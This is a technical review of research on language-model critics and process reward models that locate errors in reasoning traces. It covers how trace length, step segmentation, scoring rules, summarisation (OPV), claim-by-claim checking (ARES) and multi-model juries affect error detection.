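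Taking a majority vote over several checks did little to reduce missed errors. With a prompt that told Qwen3-8B to be more critical, a vote over eight checks raised the share of errors it located only from 18.0% to 18.8%, while its approval of flawless solutions rose from 79% to 92%. Its false alarms varied between checks, so voting removed many of them, but it missed the same errors repeatedly.

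Zhou and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's failed checks on ProcessBench and found that many merely repeated the faulty step. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the critic approved the step without redoing the arithmetic. In over-critical checks, the critic often treated wording as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the critic was already leaning towards a verdict before it wrote its check.

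To test this, they looked at the model's hidden state, the set of numbers it computes internally at each token, at the paragraph break just before each check. They took flawed solutions that the model sometimes approved and sometimes judged correctly. They then subtracted the average hidden state before a wrong acceptance from the average before a correct rejection:

$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar{h}_{\text{correct rejection}} - \bar{h}_{\text{wrong acceptance}}$$

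Adding this difference to the hidden state at each paragraph break made the model stricter. At the best setting, under-critical mistakes on ProcessBench's MATH problems fell by 33%. A similar vector for leniency, built from flawless solutions, reduced over-critical mistakes by 57%. The stricter model often also explained the error correctly, so the change affected more than its final verdict.

As mistakes of one kind fell, mistakes of the other generally rose, which suggests that much of the effect came from a shift in the model's leaning rather than better judgment. The experiment also doesn't prove that the model decides without checking. The model has read the whole solution by the time it reaches the paragraph break, so its leaning may partly reflect an error it has already detected.

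Nobody has shown that the same signal controls critics on long raw traces. On DeltaBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking shared o1-preview's tendency to treat traces as correct. Newer critics don't all have this tendency, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 raise many false alarms.

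## Do longer traces hide more errors?

Critics do worse on longer traces, but nobody has shown that length is the cause. He et al. compared F1 scores on DeltaBench traces of different lengths. Critics such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. PRMs scored lower overall, but their scores stayed about the same as traces got longer.

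He et al. think that critics struggle because they have to evaluate a long text all at once, while PRMs go through it section by section. This is plausible because a PRM has to score every section, whereas a critic that only lists the wrong sections can skip one without assessing it.

This explanation leaves some questions unanswered, though. PRMs also use earlier sections when they score a step. In the training formula in *Beyond the First Error*, for example, a step's score depends on the problem and everything up to that step, so by the end of a trace the PRM has read as much as the critic. Four of the six PRMs also had an overall macro-F1 of about 12 or less, so their scores couldn't fall much further. The critics didn't run out of context; the version of GPT-4-turbo in the test can read 128,000 tokens.

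F1 also doesn't show whether critics miss more errors in long traces or raise more false alarms. If the trace in the first worked example had 32 sections instead of 16 but still had 3 errors, the same recall and specificity would give an F1 of 0.42 instead of 0.57, even though the critic would be no more likely to miss an error.

### Results from other tasks

Long traces cause trouble even in tasks that are easier than finding errors, such as finding reflections, which are often marked by words like "wait". For *ConCISE*, a method for shortening traces, Qiao, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked the model Qwen-Max to mark every reflection and the step where the answer first appeared. Qwen-Max was reliable on traces of moderate length, but they noticed that it became less reliable beyond 5,000 tokens. They didn't measure the decline, but because of it they labeled traces of more than 3,000 tokens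 by hand for one of their comparisons.

Automatic labels also seem to get worse on longer solutions. In *Beyond the First Error*, two models labelled steps using sampled continuations, and they agreed less often when solutions were longer. But the longer solutions may have come from harder problems, and that could explain the lower agreement. Worse labels affect critics only indirectly, through PRMs that learn from them.

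Similar evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions and using tools. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models on records of agents' work. On the longest quarter of the records, accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower at judging individual steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the first error. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods found the critical error in 35% to 50% of short records but in fewer than 15% of long ones. Some of the decline in finding a specific error is expected, because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more steps to choose from.

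Not every study finds that more text makes errors steadily harder to catch. *MPBench* (2025) tests models on short solutions to problems with images, with errors between steps 2 and 10. The models judged individual steps about as well, and sometimes better, when the error came late. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people answered questions after reading a language model's output. When the output was wrong, they did best with medium-length outputs and adopted the wrong answer more often after short or long ones.

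The most controlled results come from Wang, Yang and colleagues. They tested PRO, their method of checking each step against both earlier and later steps, on an arithmetic task called Number Triangle Summation. Half of the traces contained an inserted error, and Llama-3.3-70B checked them all. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Problem size | Forward checking | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
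| 4 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| 6 | 72.3 | 79.8 |
| 8 | 46.6 | 56.5 |

The subject and the share of flawed traces stay the same here, so neither can explain the fall. But larger triangles require more additions. In the usual version of the task, each row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, so 2 starting numbers need one addition and 8 need 28. If forward checking were 99.4% reliable on every addition, and a single mistake made the verdict wrong, it would score about 85 on the largest triangles. It actually scored 46.6, so the number of additions probably isn't the whole explanation.

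Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute PRO's growing lead to the increasing distance between the step where an error starts and the step where it shows. But PRO still lost 42 points, so looking in both directions solved only a small part of the problem.

### What else changes with length

Longer traces tend to come from harder problems. The table shows the average length of the traces that *Beyond the First Error* collected from four sets of mathematics problems.

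| Problems | Level | Tokens per trace | Steps per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 2,339 | 6.9 |
| MATH500 | High school | 5,376 | 13.1 |
| OlympiadBench | Competition | 8,150 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition | 12,908 | 25.8 |

If critics do worse on harder problems, a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems would show lower scores on long traces even if length itself had no effect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of difficulty by having 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. It measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On harder problems, the models rejected more of the correct solutions, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. Wrong solutions were harder to catch when stronger models had written them.

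If the same holds for raw traces, difficulty would lower F1 on long traces mainly by causing false alarms, and wouldn't hide more errors. That is far from certain, because these models gave one verdict on each solution and didn't have to locate errors.

Longer traces also contain more errors, and not only because the problems are harder. *ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 150 problems from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On problems where a model gave both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones averaged 5,541 tokens longer for one model and 5,910 longer for the other. This pattern varies between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), unusually long traces from DeepSeek-R1 often ended in failure, but long traces were normal for QwQ and Qwen3 and didn't indicate failure. A group of long traces from several models can therefore include both ordinary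 reasoning and reasoning that has gone badly wrong.

The kind of error may change too. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures of different lengths. The models completed 88.8% of the procedure before their first mistake when it had 5 steps, but only 28.4% when it had 95. Arithmetic slips were the most common first mistake, but losing track, for example by using the wrong number or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first mistakes as the procedures got longer. A critic can often catch an arithmetic slip by redoing one calculation, but it has to look back and find the right number to catch a wrong one.

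One false alarm can also cause others. In *When the Chain Breaks*, 44% of the false alarms were steps that the detector had rejected because of an earlier false alarm. In one sample, a wrongly rejected statement led to a run of 18 flagged steps. A false alarm can affect more steps in a longer trace.

Some of the decline may come from the scoring. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) tested four small models on logic problems that needed between one and five deductions, after reversing half of the statements in each solution. The share of statements judged correctly stayed nearly constant as the solutions got longer, but the share of solutions with every statement judged correctly fell. This is what one would expect from multiplication. If a critic is right about each statement 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of $n$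 statements right with probability

$$P(\text{all correct}) = 0.85^n$$

That is 61% for 3 statements and 12% for 13. A critic whose accuracy per statement stays the same therefore appears to get worse as traces get longer, on any test that requires a perfect answer. Macro-F1 on DeltaBench is less strict, so this effect can't fully explain the drop on that benchmark.

Sorting traces by one factor, such as error position, doesn't remove the effects of others, such as task difficulty. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studied what models do after an error in their own reasoning and found that difficulty had a larger effect than position. Overall, early errors carried through 33.5% of the time and late ones 22.5%. Early errors usually have more steps left to affect, but among errors with only three or four steps remaining, late ones carried through most often, at 30.6%. These late errors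 came mostly from short chains, which were more common on the harder tasks.

### An experiment that would isolate length

Researchers could test whether length hides errors by keeping the error fixed and changing only the text around it. Suppose a trace miscounts six numbers as seven and then multiplies by 7. Researchers could make copies with 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 extra tokens of correct but unnecessary reasoning, such as checking again that each number is a multiple of 3. The added text must not recount the numbers or reach the sum in another way, because a correct count or sum would contradict the error and give the critic a clue.

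Changing the position of the padding can help separate the effect of length from the effect of distance. Padding after the multiplication makes the trace longer but leaves the miscount next to the step that uses it. Putting the same padding between the two steps keeps the total length equal, but the critic then has to connect the miscount with a multiplication thousands of tokens later. Lower recall in the second version than in the first would show an effect of distance. If recall fell equally in both, the amount of text would be the more likely cause.

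The researchers would also need padded copies without the error to count false alarms. If false alarms grew only in proportion to the added text, the critic would be just as reliable on each part of a long trace but would have more chances to be wrong. Copies padded with blank space could show whether the extra reasoning or length alone makes the critic less accurate.

No one seems to have published this experiment with a critic. The closest is a test of question answering. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. So the model could find the relevant text but still fail to use it properly.

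Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and when they masked the padding so the model couldn't attend to it. It fell by a similar amount when they moved the facts next to the question, so the distance between them can't be the only cause.

The effect varied by model and task. With 30,000 tokens of blank space added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school mathematics but nothing on adding up variables. Gemini gained 6 points on the same mathematics problems, while Claude 3.5 lost 6 points on them and 68 on multiple-choice questions. None of these models is current, and a critic's task is different because nearly all of a trace may be relevant.

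More steps don't always cause failure. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open models on chains of simple deductions over random symbols, with up to 128 links. At 128 links, all five models without long reasoning answered every problem correctly. Among the reasoning-trained models, gpt-oss-20b also got every valid trial right, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 85%. The models were solving problems, not checking solutions, but the result suggests that models can handle many steps when each one is simple and follows directly from the last.

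### The length of current traces

The AIME 2026 traces that Wang and colleagues collected average about 13,000 tokens, roughly three times the length of DeltaBench's and well beyond the range where He and colleagues saw critics' scores decline. It is unknown whether scores keep falling at that length. Newer critics may do better on long traces, particularly if they reason before answering. In *AgentProcessBench*, Gemini did much worse on the longest records without its reasoning mode but stayed fairly stable with it.

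Even a critic unaffected by length would have trouble with false alarms on such traces. Wang and colleagues' panel of models flagged 8,711 of the 295,453 steps, or about 4.5 of the 154 steps in an average trace. If the panel was right, and a critic found all of these steps while wrongly flagging only 5% of the others, it would raise seven or eight false alarms per trace, and more than 60% of its flags would be wrong.

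## Does it matter how the trace is divided into steps?

The same critique can have a recall of 0.25 or 1.0 depending on how the trace is divided into steps. It is much less clear whether the division affects how many errors a critic actually finds.

A critic needs steps to identify where an error is, but a model writes its trace as continuous text. Researchers therefore have to choose where to divide it, and every method they use has drawbacks.

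### Ways to divide a trace

Most researchers start a new step at every blank line. This method is simple and leaves the wording intact, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can split a piece of code, a calculation or a list of cases. It also works badly if a model rarely leaves blank lines. Here is another invented passage about the multiples of 4 and 6.

> Add the two counts and subtract the overlap:
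>
> 25 + 16 − 8
>
> = 33
>
> Wait, did I count 100?

Splitting at blank lines gives four steps, and nobody can judge "= 33" by itself. Wang and colleagues split at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This keeps the calculation together, but it also puts the reflection about 100 in the same step, because none of the first three lines ends with one of those marks.

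Researchers can also ask a language model to insert the step markers. Wang and colleagues decided against this because the model may split the same trace differently each time, and may alter the text while copying it, so that a critic would be checking words the original model never wrote.

DeltaBench divided traces into sections without altering their text, because GPT-4 only had to identify the steps where each section started and ended. DeltaBench then subdivided any section of more than 50 steps. The boundaries still depend on GPT-4's judgement of where one sub-task ends and the next begins.

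*Beyond the First Error* trained its Qwen2.5-7B model to mark its own steps. For the training examples, it replaced the line breaks in existing traces with spaces and had a language model divide the text again, keeping related ideas together and limiting the number and length of steps. This training produces more coherent steps, but it requires a model that researchers can train, and it can't divide existing traces.

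Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, divide the trace into steps as the model writes it. The model writes one "thought" at a time, which must contain a single observation, calculation or deduction. It stops at the end of the paragraph, and their program calls it again with the problem and all the thoughts so far. If a paragraph contains only an equation, the program joins it to the previous thought. The prompt also forbids filler such as "let me think", so the result is probably tidier than a raw trace.

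These methods produce units of very different sizes.

| Method | Material | Tokens per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line after a sentence ends | Nemotron 3 Super on AIME 2026 | 85 on average |
| GPT-4 groups steps into sections | DeltaBench | About 276 on average |
| Model trained to mark its own steps | Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 | About 500 on average |
| One thought at a time | Eight models on six sets of problems | Median of 26 to 79, depending on the model |

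The two sets of AIME traces are almost equally long, but one has 154 steps per trace and the other has 26. Different models wrote them, so writing style may explain part of the gap. Still, a per-step error rate means something different in each set.

### What a paragraph contains

Paragraphs are fairly coherent units, at least in the kind of reasoning they contain. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted steps from reasoning-trained models into 17 kinds of "mental process", such as deduction, forming a hypothesis or checking earlier work. A language model supplied most of the labels. Only one kind appeared in 82.2% of paragraphs, two in about 16%, and more than two in 2%.

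Chen and colleagues also divided 100 of the traces into sentences instead of paragraphs. The share of units with a single kind of process rose from 73.2% to 89.0%, but the average number of units per trace rose from 111.7 to 182.3, so an annotator would have 63% more units to label. They consider paragraphs a reasonable compromise.

A paragraph with only one kind of process may still be too large for finding errors. It could contain five deductions in a row, of which only the third is wrong, and a single verdict on the paragraph wouldn't show which one failed. Splitting the trace into sentences would separate the deductions, but a sentence such as "So it must be even" is hard to judge without the text before it.

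### Locating errors with and without numbered steps

Samanta and colleagues tested whether clear boundaries between thoughts help models locate their own errors. Eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters solved problems one thought at a time. When an answer was wrong, the model was told so and had to find where the reasoning first failed. In one version, it received numbered thoughts and had to give the number of the one where the error began. In the other, it received the same thoughts joined into ordinary text and had to quote the passage where the error began.

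To judge the results, the team had three Claude models find the first error in each response. It treated the step that at least two chose as the first error, or the median step if all three disagreed. All three agreed 68% of the time. A model being tested succeeded if it pointed to the first error or somewhere earlier, because the text before that point was then free of errors.

Models succeeded 65.5% of the time with numbered thoughts and 47.5% with ordinary text. But 26.9% of the answers for ordinary text were unusable, compared with 0.8% for numbered thoughts. Most of the unusable answers for ordinary text quoted words that the program couldn't find in the response. Among the usable answers, the success rates work out to about 66% for numbered thoughts and 65% for ordinary text. So nearly all of the advantage came from a number being easier to report than an exact quotation.

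The larger models may have gained a little more than that. On responses where both versions gave a usable answer, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed to a place after the first error 25% of the time with numbered thoughts and 30% with ordinary text. The three smaller models showed no clear difference.

These results may not apply to raw traces. The typical response had only 5 to 10 thoughts, depending on the model, and both versions were written one thought at a time. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of numbering the steps, but not whether writing in separate thoughts makes errors easier to find.

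### How the unit changes the score

Suppose a trace has 16 paragraphs, grouped into four sections of four, and one wrong idea fills the third section. A critic flags one paragraph in that section and also wrongly flags one in the first section.

| Unit | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Section | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

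The critique is the same in both rows. The critic missed three of four errors when the trace was divided into paragraphs, but missed none when it was divided into sections. Specificity is lower by section, because the false alarm affects one of three correct sections rather than one of 12 correct paragraphs.

Scoring by section suits a person who will read the whole section anyway. It suits training a PRM to score each paragraph less well, because it can leave wrong paragraphs unmarked. It can also credit a mistaken critique, since the section counts as a success even if the critic objects to a correct paragraph and misses the wrong one.

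Larger units also make errors look more common, because a single wrong paragraph can make a whole section wrong. If a share $q$ of paragraphs are wrong, and errors fall independently, the share of wrong sections with $k$ paragraphs each is

$$p = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $k = 4$, about 19% of sections are wrong. A critic that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.31 when graded by section, compared with 0.10 when graded by paragraph. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the difference smaller.

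Wang and colleagues warn that a model's measured error rate also depends on how finely its traces are split into steps. Their panel flagged 2.9% of the steps in Nemotron's AIME traces. If they had combined every four steps into one, the figure could have been anywhere from 2.9% to 11.8%, depending on how closely the flagged steps cluster.

### Allowing for near misses

Scorers can also keep the steps small but accept an error location that is slightly off. Wu and colleagues scored critics on OPV-Bench, their set of condensed solutions, in three ways. For a flawed solution, the strictest score required the critic to name the exact first wrong step, the second allowed it to be off by one step, and the loosest required it only to report that there was an error. The table shows accuracy in percent when the critics had no reference answer, with each verdict decided by majority vote over eight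 runs.

| Critic | Exact step | Within one step | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV-32B, the team's own checker | 71.9 | 78.2 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.7 | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.9 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 56.9 | 63.2 | 71.7 |

DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored almost 15 points higher under the loosest scoring rule than under the strictest, with the same verdicts. Only flawed solutions can contribute to that gain, and they make up about half of the benchmark. So in roughly 30% of the flawed solutions, the model detected an error but picked the wrong step. In more than half of those cases it was off by at least two steps, which is a lot in a solution of about seven steps.

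The scoring rule also affects the ranking. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B beat gpt-oss-120b by nearly 4 points when only the exact step counted, but lost by 6 when any report of an error counted. It was apparently worse at judging whether a solution was flawed, but more precise about the location when it found a flaw.

"Within one step" is a much more generous rule when there are few steps. If a critic guesses at random, and the error is equally likely to be in any of $n$ steps, its chance of coming within one step is

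$$\frac{3n-2}{n^2}$$

If a guess counts as correct when it falls within one step of the error, a random guess has a 39% chance of being correct in a trace with 7 steps but only a 2% chance in one with 154. The length of the steps also matters, since a guess that is one step off could miss the error by 85 tokens in one set of traces and by 500 in another.

Wu and colleagues also gave partial credit for near misses when they trained their checker. If $\ell$ is the true position of the first error and $\hat{\ell}$ is the checker's answer, the reward is

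$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the checker is wrong about whether there is an error} \\ \lambda^{|\hat{\ell} - \ell|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, naming the exact step earns a reward of 1, a miss by one step earns 0.5 and a miss by two earns 0.25. If only exact answers earned a reward, the checker would learn little from hard examples, because it would rarely get them right. Small differences in location also matter when several critics vote, since critics that find the same mistake may cite different steps.

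This reward treats guesses that are too early and too late alike, but they can have different consequences. In one example from Samanta and colleagues, a model had to find the distance between two parallel lines. It chose an unsuitable method in step 3 but identified step 4 as the error, so its retry from step 4 kept the bad method and produced another wrong answer. It then identified step 3, started again from there and found the right distance, 7. Starting again from step 2 would have discarded some correct work, but it would also have removed the mistake. Across all experiments, a retry was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the text it kept was free of errors.

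### Studies that change only the division

To test whether segmentation affects how well a critic finds errors, researchers would have to divide the same traces in several ways and give each version to the same critic. Three of the studies above come close, but none of them measures this effect.

In a test with ten candidate answers per AIME 2024 problem, *Beyond the First Error* compared two ways of dividing the same traces for the same PRMs. One split the traces at blank lines, and the other split them at reflection words such as "reconsider" and merged short pieces. No PRM's result differed by more than one of the 30 problems.

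This suggests that the choice between those two rules matters little for picking answers, but it is weaker evidence about finding errors. If the team ranked candidates by the last step's score alone, as in its main experiments, a PRM could have scored the earlier steps very differently without affecting the result.

Chen and colleagues also kept the traces fixed when they compared paragraphs with sentences, and the mix of mental processes stayed broadly similar. The largest change was a rise of about 6 points in the share of deductions. But their labels describe the kind of reasoning, not whether it is correct. Samanta and colleagues measured error location with the same text and models, but they also changed the form of the answer when they removed the numbers.

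A direct test would also need a measure that doesn't depend on how the trace is divided. Otherwise, for the arithmetical reasons above, a critic would appear to improve with larger sections even if it found the same mistakes. Annotators could mark the exact words that contain each error before anyone divides the trace. The critic would then give a step number and quote the words it flags, and researchers could compare the quoted words with the marked ones.

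## What helps critics find more errors?

The most reliable way to find more errors is to have a critic read the text several times and keep everything it flags in any reading. On written solutions, this finds many errors that a single reading misses and adds few false alarms. On raw traces, it also finds more errors, but false alarms rise almost as fast.

It can also help to give the critic a summary of the trace, or to have it judge one claim at a time against the earlier claims that seem sound. Other options are to train PRMs on traces that recover from mistakes and to test each step in both directions, as PRO does.

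### Summarising the trace first

Wu and colleagues built the Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV), which looks for the first wrong step in DeepSeek-V3's short summary of a trace rather than in the raw trace. Experts can also label the summary much faster. Using summaries saves less computation than it seems to, because DeepSeek-V3 still has to process the whole trace once.

Expert labels are expensive, so the team used most of them on cases where its checker's predictions were uncertain. The team started with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and repeated a four-step cycle.

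1. The current checker judges each unlabelled summary several times.
2. Experts label mainly the summaries on which its verdicts disagree most. They give the position of the first error and a short explanation.
3. The checker and other models write many full checks of each labelled summary, and the team keeps the ones that name the right step.
4. The checker trains on those checks.

To measure disagreement, the team takes the share of verdicts that agree with the most common one. If $\hat{\ell}^{(j)}$ is the step that check $j$ of $N$ names, with −1 for "no error", then

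$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N} \max_{\ell} \left|\{\, j : \hat{\ell}^{(j)} = \ell \,\}\right|$$

Suppose three of eight checks find an error at step 3, two at step 4 and one at step 6, while two find no error. The consistency is 3/8, or 0.375. The team's cutoff was 0.25 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, so this summary would go to the experts only in the second round. The team spent a fifth of its labelling budget on summaries with consistent verdicts, because a checker can be consistently wrong. It ended up with more than 40,000 labelled solutions.

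The final stage was reinforcement learning with the reward described earlier, which is −1 for a wrong verdict on whether there is an error, 1 for the exact step and something in between for a near miss. This reward discourages vague suspicion. Suppose the checker believes that a summary is flawed with probability $p$, and that its best guess at the location would then earn $g$ on average. Approving the summary earns $1 - 2p$ on average, and naming a step earns $pg - (1-p)$. Naming a step therefore pays only if

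$$p > \frac{2}{3+g}$$

If the checker is fully confident in the location, $g$ is 1 and the cutoff is 0.5. If $g$ is 0.25, the cutoff rises to 0.62.

The results fit this. The table, calculated from the published figures, shows the percentage scores of four checkers on OPV-Bench without a reference solution. Each verdict is a majority vote over eight checks.

| Checker | Flawless summaries accepted | Flawed summaries rejected | Exact first error named |
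|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, before training | 93 | 45 | 30 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 79 | 72 | 43 |
| OPV before reinforcement learning | 75 | 85 | 62 |
| OPV | 81 | 85 | 63 |

Training on expert labels nearly doubled the share of flawed summaries that the checker rejected, but the checker also rejected more flawless ones. Reinforcement learning then removed some of those false alarms without losing any detections.

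OPV's main result is an F1 of 83.1, against 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger model from Alibaba. This F1 treats flawless solutions as the positives, and the checker only has to report whether an error exists. A checker that approved everything would score about 67. When the checker must also name the exact step, OPV scores 74.7 and Qwen3-Max-Preview scores 67.3. The table is clearer evidence of OPV's lead, because OPV beat the larger model at both accepting flawless summaries and rejecting flawed ones.

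OPV may have an advantage on this benchmark, since its training data and the test data share a summarising model and labelling rules. On ProcessBench, OPV's accuracy was 80.9% when it had to name the exact step, below the 84.4% of Qwen3-Max-Preview and the 84.7% of gpt-oss-120b.

A reference solution can help a critic almost as much as OPV's training did. With one, the untrained model's accuracy on OPV-Bench rose from 61.7% to 70.5%, close to the 71.9% that OPV reached without one. This approach suits tasks such as filtering training data, where a known solution often exists.

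### Does the summary keep the errors?

OPV reads a summary of the trace, so it can miss errors that the summary leaves out or corrects. The summary is meant to leave out mistaken ideas that the model abandoned, and this doesn't weaken the final argument. It is a bigger problem when the summary silently corrects an error that the answer depends on.

One solution from the team's audit of 674,000 items shows how this could happen. The problem has three positive numbers with $a + b \le c$ and asks for the minimum of

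$$(a^4 + b^4 + c^4)(a^{-4} + b^{-4} + c^{-4})$$

The solution assumes that $a = b$ because the expression is symmetric in $a$ and $b$, and it reaches the right answer, 297/8. It later states without proof that unequal values give a larger result, and OPV rejected it for this omission. The audit used the dataset's own summaries. If DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten this one, it might have added the missing proof to avoid a logical gap, and OPV would have had no reason to reject the solution.

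Wu and colleagues describe the summary as a faithful stand-in for the trace, but they don't measure how many of the trace's errors remain in the summary. The audit found gaps that the summaries had created, but it couldn't reveal errors they had removed. People examined only items that OPV had flagged, and OPV can't detect an error that is missing from the summary.

To test whether summarising removes errors from traces, researchers could insert known errors, summarise the traces and count the errors that remain. An easier check would be to summarise traces with wrong answers and count how often the summary ends with a different answer.

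Wu and colleagues also don't compare OPV's results with those of the same checker on the raw traces. Their experiments show that training on expert labels helps a checker, but they don't show whether summarising the traces helps.

### Checking one claim at a time

A critic that accepts one false claim may then accept everything that follows from it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes ARES, a method that tries to prevent this by judging each claim against only the earlier claims that are probably sound.

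ARES starts with the facts in the problem. A language model estimates how strongly these facts support the first claim in the trace by choosing one of seven labels from "very likely" (1.0) to "very unlikely" (0.0). ARES keeps the claim with that probability, judges the next claim against whatever it has kept, and continues to the end of the trace. Because the claims it keeps vary randomly between passes, ARES averages the results of many passes.

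Let $\alpha$ be one possible selection of the earlier claims, $C(\alpha)$ the claims in it, and $E$ the language model's estimate of support. The soundness score of claim $k$ is the average support over all selections, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \Pr[\alpha] \cdot E\big(C(\alpha),\, C_k\big)$$

Here is an invented example. A box holds 12 pens. Ana buys 5 full boxes and gives away 8 pens. How many boxes does she need for the rest?

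> 1. Ana buys 5 × 12 = 60 pens.
> 2. After giving away 8, she has 42.
> 3. Three boxes hold only 36 pens, so she needs 4 boxes.

Claim 2 is wrong, because 60 − 8 is 52, and 52 pens need 5 boxes. Suppose the language model gives claim 1 a support of 1.0 and claim 2 a support of 0.2. ARES then keeps claim 2 in a fifth of its passes. In those passes claim 3 follows perfectly, so its support is 1.0. In the other passes the model knows only that Ana had 60 pens and gave away 8, so the support for claim 3 is 0. The three scores are

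$$\tau_1 = 1.0 \qquad \tau_2 = 0.2 \qquad \tau_3 = 0.2 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$$

With a cutoff of 0.5, ARES flags claims 2 and 3. A critic that judged claim 3 against all the earlier claims would accept it. ARES therefore follows the error-propagation rule, and can also detect a recovery. If the trace later included the claim that 60 − 8 = 52, that claim would score well because it follows from claim 1. A remark such as "wait, 42 can't be right" could be harder to judge, since most passes would no longer contain the 42.

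The "guarantees" in the paper's title concern the number of passes. For a trace with $m$ claims, all the estimated scores are within $\varepsilon$ of their exact values with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of passes is at least

$$N = \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 10 claims, 265 passes are enough to put every score within 0.1 of its exact value with 90% probability. The exact value is the score ARES would get if it tried every selection, and it still depends on the language model's judgments. If the model wrongly gives claim 2 a support of 1.0, more passes will not correct that error. They will only bring the estimate closer to the wrong score.

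This can take a lot of computing. By the same formula, a trace with 154 claims needs about 400 passes, or about 62,000 judgements. ARES reuses a judgement when the same selection comes up again, and on DeltaBench it needed only 31% of the theoretical number. Loosening $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the passes for 10 claims from 265 to 17, and it lowered the DeltaBench score only from 0.708 to 0.687.

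### ARES on raw traces

You et al. tested ARES on a subset of DeltaBench, with each of two small models as the judge, and compared it with simpler methods that give the same model different material to read.

| What the model reads | Macro-F1 with GPT-4o-mini | Macro-F1 with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, the problem and the earlier claims that seem sound (ARES) | 0.708 | 0.498 |
| One claim, the problem and all earlier claims | 0.699 | 0.506 |
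| One claim and the problem | 0.594 | 0.579 |
| The whole trace at once | 0.381 | 0.494 |

These figures aren't comparable with the macro-F1 scores in earlier sections. You et al. seem to average the F1 for sound claims with the F1 for unsound ones, instead of averaging over traces. Another method they tested, which apparently gave every claim the same label, scored 0.416. GPT-4o-mini scored lower than that when judging whole traces, so ARES's large lead is over a very weak baseline. Some of the weakness was in following instructions, since models that judged whole traces sometimes returned the wrong number of scores.

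With GPT-4o-mini, nearly all of the improvement came from asking about one claim at a time. Leaving out the unsound claims added only 0.009, less than the variation between test runs. You et al. explain that this gain was small because errors in natural traces spread only to a limited extent and the labels don't always mark the steps that inherit them.

With Qwen3-4B, ARES did no better than whole-trace judging. This model often accepted claims it should have rejected, and ARES can't remove a false claim that its model accepts. Qwen3-4B did best when given only the problem and the claim. Perhaps the earlier reasoning made it more likely to accept the claim, or it handled the longer input poorly.

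ARES does much better on artificial chains in which errors always spread. In a set called ClaimTrees, each problem lists rules for deriving one symbol from another, and the reasoning uses one rule that isn't on the list, which makes everything after that point unsound. One chain uses an unlisted rule to get from AZ to SG, then a listed one to get from SG to C6. The second step looks fine when judged against all the earlier claims, but ARES rejects it.

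With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 0.903 on ClaimTrees, compared with 0.628 for whole-chain judging and 0.491 for judging each claim against all the earlier ones. It still scored almost 0.9 on chains of 50 steps, where no other method scored much above 0.5. When the invalid rule had no effect on later steps, most methods did about equally well. ARES is therefore most useful when errors affect many later steps, each step is easy to check, and the user wants to know about inherited errors as well as the original one.

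### Pooling several readings

Reasoning Jury, a method Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, has several models check the same text. Each "juror" first works alone, reading the problem, the numbered steps and the final response, and lists the defects it finds. For each defect, it gives the steps involved, an explanation, a severity rating and supporting quotations.

One of the two ways to combine the lists is consolidation, in which another model reads the text together with all the lists. It is instructed to verify each defect against the text, merge duplicates and add anything the jurors missed, and not to treat agreement between jurors as evidence.

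During deliberation, a moderator decides which juror speaks next and what they should address. Wang and colleagues withhold the problem and the trace from the moderator to keep it from forming its own opinion and steering the discussion, though they didn't test whether this matters. The jurors reread the trace on each turn and can agree, object, concede or raise new defects. When a round brings no new arguments, the moderator writes the final list, which includes every defect that most jurors endorsed and any that nobody disputed.

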